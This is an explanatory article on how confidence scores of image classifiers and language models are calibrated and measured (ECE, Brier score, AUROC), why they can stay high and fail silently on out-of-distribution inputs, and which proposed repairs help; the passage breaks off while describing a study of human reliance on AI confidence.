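# Uncertainty indicators that fail silently on unfamiliar inputs, and out-of-distribution testing as the test of calibration

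## What an uncertainty indicator is and how its calibration is measured

An uncertainty indicator is any signal of how likely an answer is to be right. Image classifiers and language models both produce such signals, and people use them to decide which answers to check. For example, a clinic might run its scans through an image classifier that returns a diagnosis for each scan, along with a confidence between 0 and 1. The physician on duty cannot review every scan, so she reviews those with low confidence and accepts the other diagnoses. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) use a similar example in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* to explain why confidence matters, and they also point out that a wrong diagnosis with high confidence never reaches the physician.

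The arrangement works as long as confidence is low where the classifier makes errors. If the clinic buys a new scanner, or begins to see patients with a disease for which the classifier has no label, errors become more frequent, and confidence may or may not fall along with accuracy. A silent failure is a wrong answer that the indicator does not flag. Is an indicator dangerous if it fails silently on unfamiliar inputs, and why do some researchers treat a test on such inputs as the decisive one? Both answers depend on what it means for a confidence number to be good, and "good" has more than one meaning here.

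### Calibration

Nobody can check a single forecast of 0.8 against its outcome, because the answer is simply right or wrong. A group of such forecasts is another matter. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the usual illustration: of 100 predictions with confidence 0.8, about 80 should be correct. Write $c$ for the confidence and $y$ for the outcome, with $y = 1$ for a right answer and $y = 0$ for a wrong one. An indicator is perfectly calibrated if

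$$\Pr(y = 1 \mid c = p) = p \quad \text{for every value } p \text{ that it reports.}$$

In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) trace this definition of calibration to the statistician Dawid's "well-calibrated forecaster" of 1982.

The probability in the formula is taken over cases from a particular source, such as one clinic's scans from one year. An indicator is therefore calibrated only relative to those cases, and it can meet the condition on one set of scans but not on another.

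For classifiers with many possible answers, a stricter version of calibration requires the probability of every label to match its frequency. Minderer and colleagues use a weaker, more practical condition, as we do here, which concerns only the label the classifier returns.

### Ten forecasts, three measures

Suppose the physician goes back over ten scans whose true diagnoses she now has. The classifier gave them only three different confidence values.

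| Confidence | Scans | Right | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.7 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 0.4 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0.33 |

Seven of the ten diagnoses are right, so the base rate of correct answers is 0.7.

The most common measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts $n$ forecasts into $M$ bins by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the forecasts:

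$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $B_m$ is the set of forecasts in bin $m$. With one bin for each confidence value, the gaps are 0.10, 0.03 and 0.07, and the ECE is 0.4 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.03 + 0.3 × 0.07, or 0.07 after rounding. A perfect ECE is 0. For high-risk uses, Guo and colleagues also describe the maximum calibration error, which is the largest gap, in this case 0.10.

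Binning is necessary because real confidence values rarely repeat, but the result depends on how the bins are chosen. If the physician uses only two bins, with the boundary at 0.5, the ECE of the same ten forecasts falls to 0.05. With a single bin it is 0.01, because overconfidence in some forecasts cancels underconfidence in others, leaving average confidence (0.69) nearly equal to accuracy (0.70). Ten cases are far too few for a real estimate, but Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) warn in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that even on large samples the estimate is statistically biased, and that researchers seldom justify their choice of bins.

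The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950, needs no bins. It is the mean squared distance between forecast and outcome:

$$\mathrm{BS} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(c_i - y_i)^2$$

Lower is better. A right answer at 0.9 adds only 0.01 to the sum, while a wrong answer at 0.7 adds 0.49. For the ten scans the score is 0.139. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score only by reporting the true probability. (For several classes, many papers apply the same squared error to the whole list of class probabilities, so their values are not directly comparable with these.)

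AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures something else: discrimination, or how well the indicator ranks right answers above wrong ones. Pick one right and one wrong answer at random. AUROC is the probability that the right one has the higher confidence, with ties counting half:

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \Pr(c^{+} > c^{-}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(c^{+} = c^{-})$$

Pairing each of the seven right diagnoses with each of the three wrong ones gives 21 pairs. The right diagnosis has the higher confidence in 16 pairs, and four are ties, which count as half each, so AUROC is 18/21, or 0.86. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is chance level.

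If the classifier instead gave every scan a confidence of 0.7, the base rate, all the forecasts would fall into a single group with confidence 0.7 and accuracy 0.7. Calibration would be perfect and the ECE would be zero. But the physician could not use the confidence to choose which scans to review, because any threshold would select all of them or none. With the original numbers, she could catch two of the three errors by reviewing the three scans below 0.5, or all three errors by reviewing the six scans below 0.8.

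Conversely, an indicator can lose its calibration without any change in AUROC. If the three confidence values rise to 0.99, 0.97 and 0.95 and the scans stay in the same order, AUROC stays the same because the ranking has not changed. But the values are now badly calibrated, and a physician who still reviews every scan below 0.8 reviews none and misses all three errors.

| Indicator | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
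|---|---|---|---|
| Original (0.9, 0.7, 0.4) | 0.07 | 0.139 | 0.86 |
| Constant at the base rate (0.7) | 0.00 | 0.210 | 0.50 |
| Inflated (0.99, 0.97, 0.95) | 0.28 | 0.275 | 0.86 |

On ECE alone the useless constant beats the useful original. The Brier score puts them in the right order because it combines two properties. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, write the decomposition as

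$$\mathrm{BS} = \text{uncertainty} - \text{resolution} + \text{reliability}.$$

Uncertainty depends only on the base rate and is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 for all three indicators. Reliability is the squared calibration gap, averaged over the groups. Resolution is the average squared distance between each group's accuracy and the base rate, so it is higher when the indicator better separates easy cases from hard ones. For the original indicator, uncertainty minus resolution plus reliability is 0.210 − 0.077 + 0.006 = 0.139. For the constant indicator, reliability and resolution are both zero, so the total is 0.21. A claim that a method "improves uncertainty estimates" can refer to either reliability or resolution, depending on the measure used.

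### The main indicators

For each answer, all of these measures need only a confidence number, which can come from several sources, and a judgment of whether the answer is right.

The softmax score is the standard one for classifiers. The network computes a raw score $z_k$, called a logit, for each of its $K$ possible answers, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

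$$\pi_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

The largest probability serves as the confidence. For instance, logits of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the confidence is 0.67. A language model computes probabilities the same way at every step, over its whole vocabulary of tokens (words or pieces of words). Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the probability of the complete answer. This product shrinks as answers get longer, so researchers often correct it for length.

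Temperature scaling corrects the softmax score by dividing all logits by one number, the temperature $T$, before the softmax. It is the best-known form of post-hoc recalibration, which adjusts a trained model's confidence using held-out labelled data. At $T = 2$ the logits above become 1, 0.5 and 0, and the top probability drops from 0.67 to 0.51. The order of the answers doesn't change, so neither does accuracy. Mattei and Loureiro (2026) explain in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that $T$ is usually chosen by minimising the cross-entropy, the average negative logarithm of the probability given to the right label, on fresh labelled cases called the calibration set. At the best temperature, the loss predicted from the adjusted probabilities equals the actual loss on those cases. If the classifier gets every case in a small calibration set right, the fit pushes confidence all the way towards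 1.

An ensemble consists of several networks, each trained from a different random starting point. The user averages their probabilities. When the networks agree, the average stays high. In an ensemble of two networks that give 0.9 to different answers, neither answer can average more than 0.5.

One can also ask a language model to state its confidence in its text ("I am 80% sure"), though the number is sensitive to the wording of the request. Another method, agreement between samples, draws several answers to the same question and uses the share of the most common one as the confidence. It needs a separate run for each sample and some way of grouping answers by meaning, since "Paris" and "It's Paris" should count as one. Both methods work without access to the model's internals. A probe, by contrast, is a small classifier that takes the model's internal activations as input and learns from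 labelled examples to predict whether the answer is right.

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that a model's token probabilities can be well calibrated when its stated confidence is not, or the reverse, and they ask evaluators to name the signal they are testing. Mattei and Loureiro distinguish calibration at predicting the next token from calibration at answering questions. Strictly speaking, confidence belongs to one particular answer. In *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) reserve "uncertainty" for the spread over all possible answers to a question, but note that the literature often mixes the two terms.

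Low confidence can also have different causes. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the case itself, for example when a blurred scan fits two diagnoses equally well. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned, and more training data could reduce it. ECE and the Brier score do not distinguish between the two.

### Familiar and unfamiliar inputs

An input is in-distribution if it comes from the same source as the data used to fit the indicator, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from a different source. Much of machine learning assumes that inputs are in-distribution. Guo and colleagues state that their recalibration methods assume the training, validation and test data all follow one distribution.

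An input is out-of-distribution only relative to the data used to fit the indicator. A mathematics problem is out-of-distribution for a probe fitted on a language model's answers to trivia questions, even if the model was trained on a great deal of mathematics. A probe that worked only on trivia would fall well short of general self-knowledge, which is the ability to tell, across subjects, which questions one can answer.

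"A different source" also covers very different situations. In *What 'Out-of-Distribution' Is and Is Not*, Farquhar and Gal object to the bare definition because people may think they have made progress on OOD data in general when the progress holds only in limited cases. They distinguish four types. The following three cases matter most for calibration.

In one, called covariate shift, the inputs look different but the relation between input and label stays the same. For example, Ovadia and colleagues rotate images of handwritten digits, and a tilted 3 is still a 3. The Lamarr Institute's 2022 article *Uncertainty estimation* gives a less artificial example from autonomous driving, a pedestrian in a lion costume at carnival time. Because correct answers still exist, an evaluator can compute every measure above.

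A change in the mix of cases is harder to notice, because each case may still look familiar. Suppose half the patients at a specialist clinic have a certain disease, and a classifier diagnoses it with a confidence of 0.9 whenever a scan shows a particular shadow. If 90% of those diagnoses are correct, the confidence is calibrated. Now suppose the classifier is used in a general screening programme, where 1 person in 100 has the disease. If the shadow is still nine times as common in people with the disease as in people without it, the odds of disease given the shadow are 9 × 1/99, or 1 to 11. The diagnosis is then correct about 8% of the time, but the classifier's confidence is still 0.9.

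Finally, some inputs fit none of the available answers, which is usually called semantic shift. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, mention a food classifier that receives selfies, and Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, mention a classifier that has learned only cats and dogs. Yang and colleagues treat "label shift" as a synonym for semantic shift, but *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reserves "label shift" for changes such as a reweighting of the classes.

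In this last case every answer is wrong, so AUROC in the sense above is undefined because there are no right answers to rank above the wrong ones. ECE reduces to the average confidence, which ought to be zero, but the top softmax score over ten classes can never fall below 0.1. Ovadia and colleagues therefore report the distribution of confidence values on such inputs. Papers on OOD detection often report an AUROC, but for a different task. Yang and colleagues describe it as a measure of how well a score separates familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. A detector can separate them well and still be poor at ranking right answers above wrong ones among the familiar inputs.

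## What silent failure is and why confidence can stay high on unfamiliar inputs

Bungert, Kobelke and Jaeger (2023), in *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification*, define a silent failure as a case in which the classifier returns a wrong label with a confidence score so high that nobody checks it. They treat confidence as an error detector, with the user reviewing any case that scores below a threshold. Every answer therefore falls into one of four groups, according to whether it is right or wrong and whether its score is above or below the threshold.

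| | Confidence above the threshold | Confidence below the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Answer right | Rightly accepted | False alarm |
| Answer wrong | Silent failure | Visible failure |

Whether an error is silent therefore depends on the threshold as well as on the classifier. Among the ten scans discussed earlier, the wrong diagnosis with 0.7 confidence is silent if the physician reviews everything below 0.5, but not if the threshold is 0.8. The choice of indicator also matters. Bungert and colleagues show a misclassified image from a new clinic that had a low softmax score but a high score on another indicator, which the network had learned during training.

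A classifier that fails silently keeps returning answers, and its wrong answers look like its right ones. Engineers use a similar term, "fail-silent", for nearly the opposite behavior, in which a component stops giving output when something goes wrong. That is a safety feature because the rest of the system never acts on a wrong value.

### Calibration and silent failure

Even a perfectly calibrated classifier can fail silently. If it makes 1,000 diagnoses with a confidence of 0.9, 100 of them are wrong, and a physician who accepts everything above 0.8 misses all 100. She can use the confidence to estimate how many diagnoses are wrong, but not which ones. Conversely, a badly calibrated classifier can have no silent failures. Suppose every right answer has a confidence of 0.6 and every wrong one 0.5. These values are far from the true frequencies of 100% and 0%, but a threshold of 0.55 catches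 every error.

For this reason Bungert and colleagues call the prevention of silent failures "orthogonal to calibration". That goes a little too far, because calibration limits how common silent failures can be. If the indicator is perfectly calibrated and the physician accepts every diagnosis with a confidence of at least $t$, then at most a share $1 - t$ of the accepted diagnoses is wrong, or one in five at a threshold of 0.8. But this limit holds only for cases from the source on which the indicator is calibrated. On scans from another machine, the share of wrong diagnoses among those with a confidence of at least 0.8 could be anything.

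### Four test cases

An indicator that gives every answer a confidence of 0.05 never fails silently, because it flags every error. But it also flags every right answer, so the physician has to review all the scans herself. A count of silent failures would rank this indicator first, so the count should be reported with the number of answers the user can accept without review.

If an indicator always outputs the base rate, like the constant 0.7 discussed earlier, every error is a silent failure unless the threshold is above 0.7. If accuracy drops to 0.3 on scans from a new clinic, the indicator still outputs 0.7. It is then badly calibrated as well, and at a threshold of 0.5, seven in ten answers are silent failures.

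If the classifier correctly reads an unfamiliar input, such as a tilted 3, with high confidence, nothing has failed. An indicator that dropped on every unfamiliar input would raise a false alarm here, and an evaluator who counted any high confidence on unfamiliar inputs as a fault would penalise the classifier for generalising well. If the classifier reads the tilted 3 as an 8 with the same confidence, it has failed silently. In both cases the user sees an odd-looking digit and a high confidence score, and can tell the cases apart only by knowing the true label.

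Bungert and colleagues therefore use a measure that accounts for both errors and review. They sort the answers by confidence, accept only the most confident ones, and calculate the error rate among those. For the ten scans, the error rate is 0% if the physician accepts the top four, 14% if she accepts the top seven and 30% if she accepts all ten. With a constant indicator, it averages 30% however many she accepts, so neither of the two useless indicators lowers it. Plotting the error rate against the share of answers accepted gives the risk-coverage curve. The area under this curve, or AURC, is the error rate averaged over all cut-offs, so a lower value is better.

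### Silent failures on medical images

They used this measure to compare nine confidence scores on four medical tasks. For each task they tested the classifier on images like those in training and on several kinds of shifted images. Some shifts were artificial, such as blur, noise and changes in brightness. Others came from holding back a clinic, a laboratory batch or a variant of a disease during training. The values below are AURC in percent for the ordinary softmax score.

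| Task | No shift | Corrupted images | New site or batch | New disease variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 15.3 | 18.6 | 23.1 | – |
| Skin lesions | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 49.3 |
| Cell microscopy | 13.3 | 55.6 | 32.4 | – |
| Lung nodules | 6.7 | 8.2 | – | 12.1 |

The skin classifier was nearly faultless until it was given types of keratosis missing from its training data. Averaged over all confidence cut-offs, about half of the accepted diagnoses were then wrong. This average, called AURC, measures how many errors get past the user. It rises when the classifier makes more errors and also when confidence separates errors from correct diagnoses less well, so a rise alone doesn't show which of the two happened.

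None of the scores other researchers had designed for the purpose beat the plain softmax score across the whole range of shifts. Monte Carlo dropout, which averages the softmax score over several runs with some of the network's units randomly switched off, did best overall, though its lead was mostly small. Success on one shift was also a poor predictor of success on another. For example, one learned score was the best on skin images from a New York hospital but fell behind on images from a hospital in Barcelona.

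Some silent failures occurred without any shift, for instance on malignant lung nodules that looked benign. The definition therefore doesn't require an unfamiliar input, though unfamiliar inputs make silent failures more common. In the New York images, some malignant lesions were smaller, brighter and rounder than those in the training data. The network's internal representation placed them deep among the benign cases, so it classified them as benign with high confidence. An input can also receive high confidence without resembling anything in the training data.

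### Confidence far from the training data

The best-known explanation is a theorem in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018). A ReLU, or rectified linear unit, is the most common building block of image classifiers. It leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero, so each unit is either on or off for any input.

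As long as the pattern of on and off stays the same, the network computes the logits as a linear function plus a constant, $f(x) = Vx + a$, where the matrix $V$ has one row $v_k$ for each class. A different pattern gives a different $V$ and $a$, so the network divides the input space into a finite number of regions with flat sides, and the logits are linear within each region.

Now take an input $x$ and multiply it by a growing number $\alpha$. The input moves outwards along a straight line. Each region is convex, which means that a straight line that has left it cannot come back, and there are only finitely many regions. Beyond some point the line must therefore stay in one region for good. From there on every logit changes at a constant rate, and one class, call it $k^*$, normally has the highest rate. Its lead over the other classes grows without limit. Its confidence is

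$$c(\alpha x) = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{l \neq k^*} e^{\,\alpha (v_l - v_{k^*}) \cdot x \,+\, a_l - a_{k^*}}}$$

Every exponent goes to minus infinity, so the sum goes to 0 and the confidence to 1. The theorem holds for almost every starting point $x$, provided that no two rows of $V$ are identical in any region. Hein and colleagues consider this a very weak condition for a normally trained network.

A classifier with one input, $x$, and two classes can show the effect. Let the first class have logit $x$ and the second have logit 0, so that confidence in the first class is $1/(1 + e^{-x})$. Suppose all the training inputs lie between −3 and 3. The table gives the confidence for one familiar and two unfamiliar inputs, with and without temperature scaling.

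| Input | No scaling | $T = 2$ | $T = 5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x = 2$ | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| $x = 10$ | 0.99995 | 0.993 | 0.88 |
| $x = 50$ | above 0.99999 | above 0.99999 | 0.99995 |

Confidence is much higher at $x = 10$, far outside the training data, than at $x = 2$. A temperature of 2 lowers confidence at $x = 10$ only to 0.993. A temperature of 5 lowers it to 0.88, but confidence on the familiar input falls to 0.60, and confidence at $x = 50$ is still close to 1. At every temperature, confidence is higher at $x = 10$ than at $x = 2$. Hein and colleagues conclude that neither rescaling the softmax nor adding an option to reject low-confidence answers can reveal such inputs.

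High confidence at $x = 10$ need not be a mistake. If $x$ is the size of a tumour and the risk of malignancy keeps rising with size, 0.99995 may be about right. The theorem does not address whether the answer is correct, but it does show that the confidence is not based on evidence from that region, because there was none.

Not every classifier behaves like this. Hein and colleagues also analyse radial basis function networks, in which each logit is a weighted sum of bump-shaped functions centred on the training cases. When an input is far from every training case, these functions shrink towards zero, the logits become nearly equal, and confidence falls towards $1/K$ for $K$ classes. The effect therefore comes from the architecture of ReLU networks, not from classification itself.

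The theorem requires an input that can grow without limit, but image pixels have a minimum and a maximum value. To test how much this matters, Hein and colleagues trained networks on four image datasets and scaled up images of random noise until confidence reached 99.9%. The median scaling factor was between 1.5 and 28, depending on the dataset. After they forced the pixels back into the permitted range, confidence was still above 95% for at least 98.7% of the images on every dataset.

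Overconfidence is less extreme on less contrived images. The next table shows the average confidence of three networks trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs of animals and vehicles in ten classes. In every row but the first, none of the ten labels fits the images, so the ideal average confidence is 0.1.

| Images | Normal training | Noise added | Worst-case noise added |
|---|---|---|---|
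| CIFAR-10 test images | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Classrooms | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Random noise | 0.83 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.11 |

With normal training, confidence does fall on the unfamiliar images, from 0.95 to around 0.8, but it should fall much further. The other two columns show the remedy Hein and colleagues propose, which adds noise images to the training data and penalises the network for any confidence above the uniform level on them. In the stronger version, an algorithm first searches near each noise image for the variant with the highest confidence, and the penalty applies to that variant. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 hardly changes. Confidence drops sharply on house numbers, but there is no improvement on the CIFAR-100 photographs, which look much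 like those in CIFAR-10.

The networks remain ReLU networks after this training, so the theorem still applies to them. For the CIFAR-10 network, the training only raised the median scaling factor needed to reach 99.9% confidence from 8 to 45. The theorem doesn't cover the transformer networks behind today's language models, because their attention layers are not piecewise linear, and there is no obvious way to scale a text question as one scales an image. The theorem can serve as an analogy for language models, but evidence about them has to come from experiments.

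### Other measures of uncertainty

The top softmax probability may be the wrong number to look at. *Know Your Limits* (Ulmer and Cinà, 2020) examined several popular alternatives. One is entropy, which is high when the probability is spread over many classes. Others compare several networks, for example by the variance of their probabilities or by mutual information. Mutual information is the part of the total entropy that comes from disagreement between the networks, and it is meant to isolate epistemic uncertainty.

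Ulmer and Cinà push a single feature to an extreme instead of scaling the whole input. This suits tables of patient data, where one blood value might be far outside the usual range while the rest of the record looks normal. Once the input enters its final region, every logit tends towards plus or minus infinity, if every feature affects every logit there. The softmax saturates, so further changes in the logits no longer alter its output. Entropy depends only on that output, so it settles at a fixed level too.

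They extend the result to ensembles and to variational methods, which draw several networks from an estimated distribution over weights. Once the output of each ensemble member has settled, the average and the disagreement between members can't change either. The final confidence may not be high, because members that settle on different labels keep the average low. But Ulmer and Cinà expect a reliable indicator to become less certain as an input moves away from the training data, and these measures stop changing with distance. Their illustrations on synthetic data show wide areas of constant certainty extending outwards from the training cases, interrupted only along the boundaries between classes.

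### What a classifier has no reason to learn

Most photographs of unfamiliar objects are not extreme in this sense. A photograph of an airplane has pixel values in the same range as one of a cat. Li and colleagues, whose cat-and-dog classifier was an earlier example of semantic shift, explain high confidence on such images differently. Training on cats and dogs favours features that separate the two. Suppose pointed shapes are evidence for a cat, because cats have pointed ears. An airplane has pointed shapes too. The many features that distinguish it from both animals never helped to reduce the training loss, so the network may not represent them. The airplane can then score high as a cat even though, to a person, it looks like neither animal.

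Li and colleagues measured a case similar to the hypothetical airplane example. They trained a network to tell airplanes, cats and trucks apart, which it did with 95% accuracy, and then gave it images of dogs. A network can separate cats from trucks without learning any features that separate cats from dogs, and in this network's internal features, the dogs overlapped almost completely with the cats. A detector that flags inputs whose features lie far from those of the training data distinguished the dogs from the familiar images with an AUROC of 0.537, barely above chance.

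According to Li and colleagues, confidence fails to detect unfamiliar inputs because it measures doubt about which of the available labels to choose, not doubt about whether any of them fits. Either kind of doubt can occur without the other. A familiar photograph with several objects in it can have low confidence because more than one label is correct. On such photographs from ImageNet, a large collection with 1,000 classes, softmax-based scores separated familiar from unfamiliar images with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Conversely, pictures of striped textures, which belong to none of the classes, had the same spread of confidence as ordinary test images. In Li and colleagues' tests of 14 networks, a threshold that accepts 95% of the familiar images also accepted, on average, more than 60% of the unfamiliar ones.

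They found the same pattern in text. A language model that had learned to judge whether one sentence follows from another accepted over 90% of the examples from two other datasets as familiar. But a missed detection is a silent failure only if the answer is also wrong, and many of these confident answers may well have been correct, because one of the two datasets, SNLI, has the same task and three labels as the training data.

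### Proposed repairs

If detection fails because training never required the network to learn the right features, more elaborate scores should not help much, and Li and colleagues report that they don't. Methods that combine internal features with logits improved detection for some networks and datasets but had no consistent advantage over methods that use either one alone.

Outlier exposure trains the network to be uncertain on a collection of unfamiliar images. It helped on most tests with new classes, though not on handwritten digits, which look very different from the photographs in the collection. But accuracy fell by more than 10% on images with covariate shift, which still have a correct label.

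A related idea is to add an extra class for "anything else". Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. The network correctly put bottles and cans in the extra class, since they resemble cups, but had trouble with hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. The extra class works if one can predict what the unfamiliar inputs will look like.

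Estimates of epistemic uncertainty from ensembles or Bayesian methods can fail to flag unfamiliar inputs, even though they are supposed to grow where data are lacking. They measure uncertainty about the network's weights, which nearly disappears with enough familiar data. A classifier trained on unlimited pictures of cats and dogs would have almost no epistemic uncertainty left, so it could fail to flag a picture of an airplane. In an experiment with three classes, detection of unfamiliar inputs got worse as the training set grew, approaching that of a single ordinary network.

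Larger networks and more training data improved detection, but slowly. To see how much information the features contain, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on both familiar and unfamiliar examples, though no detector has the unfamiliar ones in practice. Even with features from the largest model, an image network pretrained on internet data, the classifier's AUROC was more than 5 percentage points below perfect on a difficult set of new classes. They call this gap irreducible, but it is a limit for linear classifiers, and a more flexible one might do better. The usual detectors performed well below the linear classifier, so they left some of the information in the features unused.

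Generative models estimate how probable an input is under the training distribution, but even a perfect one can fail to identify unfamiliar inputs. In a one-dimensional example from Li and colleagues, familiar inputs follow a bell curve centred on 0, and unfamiliar ones follow a bell curve centred on 2. A perfect model of the familiar data gives the inputs −2 and 2 the same probability, although 2 is far more likely to be unfamiliar. A model whose centre is much too far to the left describes the familiar data badly but ranks the inputs correctly, because its probability falls steadily from left to right across the data. Deciding whether an input is unfamiliar also requires knowing how probable it is under the distribution of unfamiliar inputs, and the familiar data contain no information about that.

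Li and colleagues conclude from these results that classifiers trained only on familiar classes are unsuited to detecting unfamiliar inputs. This applies only partly to uncertainty indicators, because their task is to flag errors. When a correct answer exists, an indicator can do this without recognising that the input is unfamiliar. But when none of the labels fits, every answer is wrong, so flagging errors and detecting unfamiliar inputs become the same task.

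### Overconfidence before training

Cheon and Paik (2026) trace part of the problem to the state of the network before it has learned anything. Their study from KAIST in South Korea, *Brain-inspired warm-up training with random noise for uncertainty calibration*, appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. The preprint, *Pretraining with random noise for uncertainty calibration* (2024), describes the experiments in detail.

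An untrained network with ten classes should have a confidence of 0.1. But its random initial weights produce random differences between the logits, which the softmax turns into higher probabilities for some classes. Cheon and Paik found that untrained networks were overconfident and biased towards particular labels. Their confidence exceeded their accuracy from the start, and the two never matched during ordinary training.

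Their remedy is a warm-up before the real training. The network trains on images of pure noise with random labels, both new at every step. With nothing to memorise and no pattern to find, it minimises its loss by giving each class the same probability. After the warm-up, confidence was close to chance on noise and on real photographs the network had not yet learned to classify. Confidence then rose roughly in step with accuracy during normal training on real data.

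Cheon and Paik tested networks with two to six layers, using 500 to 32,000 CIFAR-10 images. The warm-up reduced the ECE in every combination, most clearly in deep networks with little data, where overconfidence was worst. In the main comparison, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. On images of house numbers, which the networks had never learned, the warm-up lowered confidence toward chance level and made it better at separating familiar from unfamiliar images.

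However, Hein and colleagues' method, which also used noise, worked very well on house numbers but made no difference on photographs similar to the familiar ones. The preprint has no comparable test after training on real data, so it remains open whether the warm-up helps with such photographs. The networks also use ReLUs, so their confidence will still approach 1 far enough from the data. Cheon and Paik acknowledge that they used small networks and simple tasks and did not test large language models. They predict that the method will work for any model whose output is a probability distribution.

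*Nature Machine Intelligence* published the study in April 2026. *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, a preprint from October of that year, reports that models are better calibrated early in training or fine-tuning and become overconfident as it continues. It proposes keeping the model's early predictions and features as an anchor and penalising later departures from them. The experiments covered eight models, including the language models Llama and Qwen. The two findings are compatible, since a network can start overconfident, improve for a while and become overconfident again. But if most of the overconfidence in large models develops late, a better starting point will remove only part of it.

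## Why silent failure on unfamiliar inputs is held to be dangerous

A silent failure does harm only when someone acts on the wrong answer, so an argument that it is dangerous has to take account of the user as well as the classifier. It needs four premises:

1. Answers are wrong more often on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones.
2. Users let the indicator decide which answers to check.
3. The indicator flags a smaller share of the errors on unfamiliar inputs, so it fails where the answers fail.
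4. Nothing else warns the user.

If all four premises are true, unchecked errors accumulate among the unfamiliar cases while the user sees only high confidence. Each premise can be more or less true, and a numerical example shows how much the degree matters.

### An example with 1,000 scans

Suppose the clinic's classifier reads 1,000 scans, 50 of which come from a new scanner. The classifier misdiagnoses 4% of the familiar scans and 40% of the unfamiliar ones. The indicator flags 90% of the errors on familiar scans but only 10% of the errors on unfamiliar ones. The physician reviews every flagged scan, corrects every error she finds, and accepts all other diagnoses.

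| | Familiar scans | Unfamiliar scans |
|---|---|---|
| Number of scans | 950 | 50 |
| Wrong diagnoses | 38 | 20 |
| Flagged and corrected | 34.2 | 2 |
| Silent failures | 3.8 | 18 |

The unfamiliar scans make up 5% of the total but account for, on average, 18 of the 21.8 silent failures per 1,000 scans, or 83%. If the clinic had tested the indicator only on familiar scans, it would have expected 4 silent failures per 1,000 scans instead of almost 22.

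In general, let $u$ be the share of unfamiliar cases, $e$ the error rate and $m$ the share of errors that the indicator misses, with subscripts for unfamiliar and familiar cases. The unfamiliar share of all silent failures is

$$S = \frac{u\,e_u m_u}{u\,e_u m_u + (1-u)\,e_f m_f}$$

The probability of a silent failure is 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 for an unfamiliar scan and 0.04 × 0.1 = 0.004 for a familiar one. The risk is 90 times higher for unfamiliar scans because the classifier's error rate is ten times higher and the indicator misses nine times the share of errors. Either factor alone would cause far fewer silent failures. If the indicator caught 90% of the errors on unfamiliar scans, as it does on familiar ones, unfamiliar scans would account for 34% of the silent failures. If it still missed 90% of those errors but the classifier made no more errors than usual, the share would be 32%.

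### More errors on unfamiliar inputs

The example assumes a tenfold rise in errors, which is steeper than most measured ones. In *Improving Confidence Estimates for Unfamiliar Examples*, Li and Hoiem trained image classifiers on part of a population and tested them on the rest. A gender classifier trained on faces aged 18 to 59 misclassified 2.8% of faces in that age range and 14.7% of younger and older ones. The error rate for telling cats from dogs rose from 1.6% on familiar breeds to 9.5% on new ones. The error rate for sorting animals into mammals, birds, fishes and herptiles (reptiles and amphibians) rose from 10.4% on familiar species to 29.1% on new ones. With a fivefold rise, about what the face classifier showed, the clinic's unfamiliar scans would still account for 70% of its silent failures.

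Error rates rose less in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* (2021), by Liu, Lai and Tan. They trained models to predict whether defendants would reoffend and to guess people's professions from short biographies. On unfamiliar cases, accuracy fell from 68.4% to 55.0% on one set of court data, from 65.5% to 56.1% on another, and from 84.1% to 76.6% on the biographies, so none of the error rates doubled.

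An unfamiliar source can also be easier to classify than the familiar one. A new scanner might produce sharper images, and the classifier might then make fewer errors. In both studies the researchers chose which groups to hold back, so the results show what can happen but don't measure the average effect of replacing a clinic's machine. The premise is a generalisation with exceptions, and a user can't know in advance whether her case is one of them.

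### Reliance on the indicator

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, tested whether people notice that a confidence score is too high. Their 126 participants had to say which of three cities a photo showed. They made their own choice, saw an AI suggestion with a confidence score, and then gave a final answer. The AI was right 70% of the time for all participants, but its average confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group.

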